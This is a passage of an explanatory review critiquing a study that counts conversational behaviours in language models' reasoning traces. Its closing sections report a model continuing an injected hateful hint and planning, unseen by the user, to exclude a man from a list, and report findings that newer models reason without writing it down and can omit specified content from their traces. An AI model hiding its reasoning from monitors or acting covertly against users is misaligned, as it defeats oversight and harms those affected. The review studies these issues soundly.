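Steering imposed a style on a model that had already finished training. Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model would develop conversational behaviours unprompted. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, to solve Countdown puzzles, and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to count the four behaviours throughout training.

### The reward and the curves

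Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had already trained the same base model on the same puzzle, and Kim and colleagues follow that design closely. In each of 250 training steps, the model made four attempts at each of 128 puzzles. Every attempt earned a reward:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format was 1 if the model put its reasoning and answer between the required tags. A wrong answer in the right format therefore earned 0.1, and a correct one earned 1. The model earned no reward for asking questions or disagreeing.

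Every ten steps, the model attempted 1,024 puzzles that the researchers had kept out of training, and Gemini used the prompt for conversational behaviours to annotate the traces. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-answering increased first, then perspective shifts and conflicts rose together. Shifts declined after about step 160, while question-answering and conflicts kept rising. Reconciliation barely changed.

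Kim and colleagues attribute the decline in shifts to the model reaching answers with fewer changes of approach. They take reconciliation staying flat as a sign that the approaches competed instead of combining. But Countdown leaves little to reconcile, since a calculation either equals the target or doesn't.

Searching for answers could raise the other counts without any debate. A trace that tries five sums and rejects four is more likely to end in a correct answer than a trace that tries one. Training rewards the whole trace, including the rejections, so the model learns to try a sum, reject it and try another. Gemini can count each try as question-answering and each rejection as a conflict.

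Kim and colleagues also don't describe adjusting these curves for response length. In the earlier experiment, Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, just as its accuracy improved. Late in training, their model stopped commenting on its sums and tried one after another until it found the right one. A judge that reads only the text would miss that kind of checking.

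The timing of the peak in shifts is uncertain too. The researchers smoothed the curves with a moving average that gives recent values more weight. If they applied it across the checkpoints, the smoothed line would lag a steady trend by about 40 steps, and the real peak may have come earlier, closer to step 120.

LLM judges can also reverse the trends that human annotators find, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of how models revise their reasoning at different stages of training. Fifty of the 80 traces in Kim and colleagues' reliability check came from this training run. Kim and colleagues could therefore test for this problem by plotting the human rater's counts against the training step, but they report only the overall agreement.

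### Ten sums at step 40, eight at step 120

The supplement includes one annotated trace from step 40 and one from step 120. In the step 40 trace, the model has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28 (one solution is 28 + 53 + 12 − 64). It lists ten expressions without working any of them out, and nine use numbers that are not in the puzzle. It settles on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. Gemini identified a single voice in this trace and gave it the highest possible score for conscientiousness.

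By step 120, the model does much better, but it tries eight sums and still fails to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44.

| Attempt | Total the model gave | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| (66 − 56) + 44 − 3 | none | 51 |
| 56 − (66 − 3) + 44 | none | 37 |
| (56 + 66) + 44 − 3 | none | 163 |
| 56 − 66 + 3 + 44 | 37 | 37 |
| (66 + 44) + 56 − 3 | 164 | 163 |
| (3 + 44) + 56 − 66 | 37 | 37 |
| 44 + (66 + 56) − 3 | 163 | 163 |
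| 56 − 66 + 44 − 3 | 31 | 31 |

The model now uses all the given numbers and no others, and it correctly labels each result as a miss. But its eight attempts use only addition and subtraction, and they produce only four different totals. Those operations alone cannot reach the target of 14, which is even. The four numbers add up to 169, and changing a plus to a minus changes the total by an even amount, so every such total is odd. Multiplication solves the puzzle: 44 − (66 − 56) × 3 = 14.

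Gemini counted a perspective shift when the model wrote "Maybe we can try using negative numbers" before its last attempt. But the arithmetic contains no new approach, since that attempt starts with 56 − 66, exactly as the fourth one did.

Gemini split the step-120 trace into two voices, one that calculates and one that comments on the results. The table totals Gemini's codes for each voice.

| Behaviour | Step 40, only voice | Step 120, calculating voice | Step 120, commenting voice |
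|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective shift | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verification | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Disagreement (Bales) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tension (Bales) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Every failed sum received one code each for question-answering, conflict and verification. With the Bales prompt, however, Gemini found no disagreement in the first four of these sums.

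The trace reads more like one pupil getting discouraged than two people arguing. All eight conflicts fall within the calculating voice. The commenting voice never contradicts it and only confirms that it has failed, with remarks such as "We are still not finding a solution." Eventually it suggests that the puzzle might be impossible. It could have helped at that point to ask why nobody had tried multiplying, but neither voice does.

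The personality profiles do not make the two voices more distinct. In the main text, Kim and colleagues describe a methodical problem-solver and an exploratory trial-and-error thinker high in openness and extraversion. They associate neuroticism with the reflections on whether the puzzle can be solved. The supplement, however, describes the methodical voice as the one that works by trial and error. Neither voice scores above 2 out of 5 for extraversion, and both score 2 for neuroticism, the same as the single voice at step 40.

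### The meaning of "we"

Kim and colleagues see the model's change from "I" at step 40 to "we" at step 120 as a sign that the two personas recognise "their collectivity". But a mathematician working alone also writes "we need to find x", meaning the writer and the reader, or nobody in particular. The step-120 trace opens the same way, with "we need to find a combination". Later, the model writes, in the commenting voice, "I can keep trying different combinations" and switches to "we" in the next sentence, with no sign that another party has joined in.

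The researchers' own training data contain stronger evidence against their reading of "we". For a later experiment, they collected solutions that they labelled as monologues, and the first printed example begins "To solve this problem, we need to use the relationship". But DeepSeek-R1's chemistry trace, in which Gemini found five voices, contains "I recall" and "I found a better way". In these examples, "we" does not go with a larger number of voices, so it more likely has its ordinary mathematical meaning.

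### Habits from the base model

According to the paper, the conversational behaviours developed spontaneously. The researchers did not reward them directly. But Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-3B already checked results and abandoned failed approaches before reinforcement learning, much more often than Llama-3.2-3B did. They point out that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. After the same training, their Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and their Llama model about 30%.

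The same question arises for DeepSeek-R1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined answers from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to 500 mathematics problems and found words such as "Aha" and "wait" in them. Answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model by reinforcement learning, included self-reflection more often, but this did not necessarily make them more accurate.

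Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers or the researchers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. Models usually began using it after training on data that contained worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning could then multiply how often they used it, as it did in two released families of models.

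The step-120 trace fits this pattern, since it contains many failed sums but no "wait" or "hmm". Rewarding correct answers seems to have taught Qwen-2.5-3B to search and check its results, but it did not produce, at least in this example, the self-interrupting style that makes DeepSeek-R1's traces sound like conversation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek-R1 acquired that style.

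### A head start from dialogues or monologues

To test the effect of a model's earlier training, Kim and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B-IT write 600 solutions as dialogues among two, three or four characters, and solutions to the same problems as monologues. All of the solutions reached the correct answer. They fine-tuned one copy of the small model on 500 dialogues and another on 500 monologues, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

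| Model and training step | Fine-tuned on monologues | Fine-tuned on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 18% | 40% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reports that Qwen without fine-tuning had 6% accuracy at step 40, so both kinds of example helped a great deal. It calls this comparison perhaps the strongest piece of evidence in the study. The comparison is better evidence than the rising counts because the researchers changed the examples and measured the effect.

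The paper is inconsistent about how long the advantage lasts. The main text says that the models fine-tuned on dialogues "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", meaning higher accuracy once learning levels off. A figure caption says that both kinds of model "eventually converge". *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* concludes from the charts that the two Qwen models ended up almost equal and the two Llama models did not. The caption therefore seems right about Qwen and the main text about Llama. For Qwen, the dialogues sped up learning but made little difference to the final result. The lightly edited abstract on the ICML website is more cautious than the January one. Kim and colleagues now claim faster improvement only over base models and leave out the monologues.

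The two datasets also differ in more than the number of speakers. The prompt for the dialogues told Qwen-2.5-32B-IT not to be too polite and added that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". The prompt for the monologues asked only for step-by-step reasoning. In one printed problem, which depends on whether 2 and 7 share a common factor, the first character in the dialogue wrongly rejects that pair of numbers, the second objects with "Wait a second", and the first admits the mistake. The monologue gets the point right immediately. A model therefore gets practice in recovering from an error only if it imitates the dialogue.

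(That problem and the other two printed examples are not Countdown puzzles, although the methods describe both datasets as solutions to Countdown. The researchers may have used a wider mix of problems than they report, or taken the examples from another set.)

Results from Gandhi and colleagues suggest that practice in recovering from errors is what matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown traces that Claude-3.5-Sonnet had written to demonstrate backtracking and similar habits, and they don't describe any cast of characters in those traces. After reinforcement learning, the model matched or outperformed Qwen. Traces with the same habits but wrong answers worked equally well. With traces of the same length filled with placeholder text, the model scored about 30 to 35%, roughly its score without fine-tuning, so the advantage of dialogues is unlikely to come from their extra length.

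Fine-tuning on monologues may also have lowered Llama's performance. Under nearly the same training, Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model reached about 30% by step 250 without fine-tuning, while the Llama model fine-tuned on monologues levelled off around 18%. The experiments are not identical, but part of the 22-point gap at step 150 could come from examples that trained the model never to express doubt about its own reasoning.

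In a last experiment, Kim and colleagues took models fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues and trained them to judge whether political claims were true, using 23,299 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. These models improved faster at first than models without fine-tuning. The researchers did not include models fine-tuned on monologues, so they could not rule out that any worked examples of reasoning would have had the same effect.

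To isolate the effect of several speakers, the researchers would need a third set of examples, in which one writer makes and corrects the same mistakes as the characters in the dialogues. The Llama experiment may already have come close, because the researchers merged all the characters' turns into a single block of reasoning for that model. The paper does not specify whether the merging also removed the speaker labels. If it did, the largest advantage in the comparison came from text that looked much like one person changing their mind.

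## Other ways of classifying the same passages

Several teams have studied the same kinds of doubt and correction without assuming more than one speaker. Gandhi and colleagues count four problem-solving habits, using a prompt that Kim and colleagues borrowed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides traces into stages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) labels individual sentences.

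| Scheme | Unit | Annotator | Speakers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational behaviours (Kim and colleagues) | Instances in a whole trace | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Several perspectives |
| Cognitive behaviours (Gandhi and colleagues) | Instances in a whole response | GPT-4o-mini | One |
| Stages (Marjanović and colleagues) | A continuous stretch of reasoning | GPT-4o, with the researchers inspecting its work | One |
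| Sentence labels (Venhoff and colleagues) | A sentence | GPT-4o | One |

### Checking and backtracking

Gandhi and colleagues chose four habits that are easy to identify and depart from linear reasoning. Two of these overlap with conversational behaviours.

| Cognitive behaviour | Example phrase | Closest conversational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking a result | "Let's verify this result by..." | Conflict of perspectives, if the check fails |
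| Backtracking: giving up a failing approach for another | "This approach won't work because..." | Perspective shift, often with conflict |
| Subgoal setting: splitting up the problem | "To solve this, we first need to..." | None |
| Backward chaining: working back from the target | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | None |

Every backtrack fits the definition of a perspective shift, because it involves a move to a different approach. But a model that solves a problem with algebra and then tries geometry has shifted without backtracking. Verification and conflict overlap less. One of the prompt's examples of verification, "Since 25 is not equal to 22", could also count as a correction, but a check that succeeds contains no conflict. Question-answering and reconciliation have no equivalent among the cognitive behaviours.

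Where the schemes overlap, Gemini and the human rater agreed more closely on the cognitive labels. Their ICC(3,1) was .981 for verification and .921 for backtracking, higher than for any of the conversational behaviours, but only .559 for subgoal setting and .578 for backward chaining. The closer agreement doesn't show that the cognitive labels are more accurate, since most of the sample came from Countdown, where a failed check is hard to miss, and backtracking is a narrower category than perspective shift.

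The overlap is a problem for the structural equation model of accuracy. The model includes a path from social behaviours to cognitive ones, as if a disagreement came first and prompted a check, but in "derivative? No." the word "No" is both the disagreement and the check.

In that model, the social pathway is much larger than the cognitive one, which appears to favour the conversational scheme. But the cognitive prompt suits Countdown much better than the problems in this analysis. It defines verification as comparing the current result with the target, and a question about hydrogen atoms has no target number. Gemini evidently applied the definition loosely when it coded the chemistry trace. Across thousands of such problems, an ill-fitting definition could easily hide a link between checking and accuracy.

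Gandhi and colleagues also searched 200,000 web documents about mathematics for the four habits. After they continued pretraining a Llama model on pages rich in these habits, it improved during reinforcement learning as much as Qwen did. A model can therefore learn the habits from people's online mathematical writing. That writing includes both forum threads and lecture notes, so we can't tell from this result whether the number of authors matters. Training one model on the threads and another on the notes might help us find out.

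### Stages and repeated doubts

Marjanović and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, built their scheme by reading DeepSeek-R1's traces. They found four stages:

1. Problem definition, in which the model restates the task.
2. The bloom cycle, in which it breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
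3. Reconstruction cycles, in which it reconsiders that work, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively".
4. The final decision.

They wrote rules and annotated examples by hand, had GPT-4o apply them to 400 traces (100 from each of four kinds of task), and inspected the results.

One of their examples is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. Treating the three as a block gives the correct answer, 5! × 3! = 720. DeepSeek-R1 gets 720 early on and then produces many cycles of text doubting it.

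| Cycle | What DeepSeek-R1 does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixes one person's seat and gets 240 | Rebloom: a new approach followed through |
| 13 | Thinks about fixing seats again and gets 240 again | Rumination: an old approach re-examined |
| 18 | Starts on a different formula and drops it | Abandonment |
| 20 | Tries an example with a fixed seat and gets 480 | Rebloom |

All four cycles begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and Gemini would probably count a perspective shift in each, even though cycle 13 adds no new perspective. The conversational scheme cannot distinguish a new idea from the return of an old one, a problem that also affected its coding of the Countdown trace from step 120.

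Marjanović and colleagues measure rumination without a judge. They calculate how often five-word sequences repeat, and how varied the vocabulary is:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

N is the number of words in the text, and p(w) is the share of them that are the word w. Four different words score 1, while "wait so wait so" scores 0.5. On both measures, DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues interpret the higher counts of shifts and conflicts on hard problems as a sign that difficulty prompts conversation. Some of the increase may come from the model repeating the same doubt, and they could check how much by running the five-word measure on their own traces.

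DeepSeek-R1's training history is a further difficulty. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a model on thousands of worked examples, including traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. After reinforcement learning, this model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek filtered heavily. It then returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on those examples and 200,000 others, and applied reinforcement learning again. Marjanović and colleagues warn that any human-like patterns may come largely from this selection of data.

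The warning contradicts Kim and colleagues' conclusion that social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning "rather than through explicit human supervision or fine-tuning". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but none of this fine-tuning, would have been a better test of that claim. Its instructions described a single thinker, an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind".

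The stages may not apply to every reasoning model. In a later check, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as DeepSeek-R1 does, but OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. If a capable model can reason in another style, the back-and-forth in DeepSeek-R1's traces is probably only one way to reason well.

### Labels for single sentences

Venhoff and colleagues use six labels: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They compared five small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five baseline models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, and the baselines wrote 14.4.

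Each label's score is its share of all sentences, so a longer response does not automatically score higher. This is easier to interpret than a regression that controls for the logarithm of length. Uncertainty, backtracking and example testing took up a larger share of the distilled models' sentences, and adding knowledge took up a smaller share. Initialising and deduction were about equal. The result supports Kim and colleagues' finding that reasoning models hedge more, without any reference to tension in a group.

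They also steered three of the distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the one that Kim and colleagues steered. To find a direction for backtracking, they averaged the model's activations over backtracking passages and subtracted the average over all the text:

u = mean(backtracking) − mean(all text)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). They then estimated how strongly the direction affected the model's next-token predictions at each layer. They steered at the layer with the largest effect, excluding early layers that mostly represent individual words. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction produced more backtracking and subtracting it produced less. This test measured the amount of each behaviour, not accuracy.

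Most of the labels had clearly different directions. The same method could be used on the conversational behaviours. If the direction for perspective shift turned out to be almost the same as the one for backtracking, the two labels would probably describe one process. (Either direction might still represent little more than the word "wait", as Ma and colleagues found for many autoencoder features.)

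*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in models' reasoning traces, and in the explanations in their final answers, using a scheme from education that runs from remembering to more demanding kinds of thinking. Evaluating made up 18.8% of steps in the traces but 5.4% in the final answers, where remembering and applying accounted for nearly three quarters. The paper likens the traces to people thinking aloud and the final answers to concise solutions.

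That contrast looks a lot like the one between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, but here the same models wrote both texts. Part of the difference within the study's model pairs may therefore come from comparing drafts with finished text.

### One writer or several

The best argument for the social reading is that the other schemes lose the connections between passages. In the chemistry trace, for example, DeepSeek-R1 twice objects to a comparison with benzene before accepting it. Sentence labels would reduce this to a list of knowledge, backtracking and deduction, without showing that each objection responds to a particular suggestion or that the model eventually accepted the suggestion. The social categories of question-answering and reconciliation at least require two related passages.

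A single writer can also answer their own question and return to an idea they had rejected. This reading is simpler, since it needs only a writer who makes mistakes and notices some of them. It also explains why Gemini placed all eight conflicts in the step-120 Countdown trace inside one voice, which is harder to explain on the social reading. But a simpler description can miss a real pattern. Describing the trace as several voices would be justified if the voices predicted something that the corrections alone did not.

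| Test | Prediction if the structure is social | Prediction if one writer is correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next passage's label from earlier labels, then add the identity of the voice | The voice improves the prediction | The voice adds little |
| Fine-tune on examples that keep the errors and corrections but have one narrator | Part of the advantage of dialogues disappears | The advantage remains |
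| Compare the internal directions for perspective shift and backtracking | They differ clearly | They are nearly the same |

The first test requires one judge to label the passages and another to assign them to voices. If a single judge did both, it could choose voices to fit the labels, as Gemini seems to have done when it assigned so many sentences beginning with "But" to the Critical Verifier.

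*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists three internal processes that would fit the evidence. The model may repeat patterns of speech that it has learned are useful. It may internally represent reasoning entities that have different roles and exchange something like ideas. Or it may form several hypotheses, and combining them into one text may produce something that resembles a conversation. Only the second is a society in more than a loose sense. All three could produce the same trace, so a judge that reads only the trace cannot tell which one did.

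### Follow-ups and criticism

No independent team appears to have repeated the study's counts on new traces. The closest follow-up is by Herrmann and colleagues, who looked for their eight personas inside the models as well as in the text. They calculated a direction for each persona from differences in activations, then tracked how closely the model's activity matched each direction at each step. They test whether the active persona matches the wording, whether the pattern predicts a correct answer, and whether steering with it changes the model's behaviour. The second test addresses a gap in the original study, which did not examine whether more varied voices go with better answers. Success on all three would show that the roles correspond to something inside the model, but not that the model contains separate speakers.

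Some of the original researchers have since made stronger claims. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) states that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks", and cites the steering and fine-tuning experiments as proof. Those experiments used only small models, so they cannot show what accounts for the advantage of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The paper also states that none of the models were "trained to produce societies of thought", but nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm this for DeepSeek-R1 without seeing its filtered training examples.

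Evans, quoted in *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, summarises the rates of such behaviour as "hundreds to thousands of percent higher" than in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The study's averages support "thousands" for a few of the Bales roles. Tension, for example, is about 2,600% higher in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3. The four conversational behaviours are about 110% to 220% higher, before any adjustment for length.

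*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) makes a broader criticism of human vocabulary. It draws on hundreds of thousands of research articles to show that human terms are common and increasing in work on language models. It accepts that these terms are often useful but argues that the assumptions behind them, such as that models must reason in natural language, can narrow research. The criticism also applies to the rival schemes, because "rumination" is as human a term as "reconciliation", and describing a passage as a writer correcting mistakes still compares the model to a person. Marjanović and colleagues give a reason for caution about such comparisons, because they found that DeepSeek-R1 keeps re-examining points it has just confirmed with confidence, which they contrast with how people monitor their own progress.

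### Reasoning that is not in the text

Every scheme described here classifies written text, which may leave out much of the computation that produces an answer. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how models judge sentences of the form "it is raining but I don't believe it", analyses 1,741 traces as further behaviour and not as a view of the underlying mechanism, because earlier work found that traces are not always faithful. If traces are treated this way, the counts by Kim and colleagues are still a reasonable description of how reasoning models write, but their explanation of why the models succeed needs evidence beyond the text.

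Traces can still affect what a model outputs, though. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' traces. In two samples that the paper examines closely, the hint expressed a hateful preference in the first person, and the model continued as though the preference were its own. In one, it planned to leave a man off a list and noted that the user would not see why.

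These two traces had a real second author, yet no voice in them objected to what that author had written. If the traces were debates among perspectives, an objection would have been most likely there. But two samples are few, and a first-person hint makes a first-person continuation more likely. Wording the same hint as "you should leave him out" would be a fairer test of whether the model treats it as someone else's view.

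The gap between text and computation is growing in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

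One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional.

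So when a method counts passages, the absence of a behaviour from a trace is weak evidence that the model didn't do it. A model that silently considers and rejects five approaches would score zero for conflict, and its trace would look like DeepSeek-V3's. If Gemini counted fewer conversational behaviours in Astra's traces than in DeepSeek-R1's, that would not show that Astra's reasoning was less like a debate. The same doubt applies to a lesser extent within the original study, because its instruction-tuned models may also have compared options without writing this down.

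AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that instructions can change what a model writes about its reasoning, and the instruction-tuned models in the "societies of thought" study produced their traces when asked to. Because the test used explicit instructions, it does not measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

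DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are much older than Astra and probably depend more on their written reasoning. If they resemble the earlier models that AISI tested, they could not solve a long problem without written steps, so their traces should contain much of the work. Researchers can test this directly because both models are open. They could take half-finished traces and delete the passages that Gemini coded as conflict, then delete other passages of the same length from copies of those traces and have the model finish both versions. If accuracy fell more when the conflict passages were deleted, the model was using them, whether they came from several perspectives or from one writer reconsidering.
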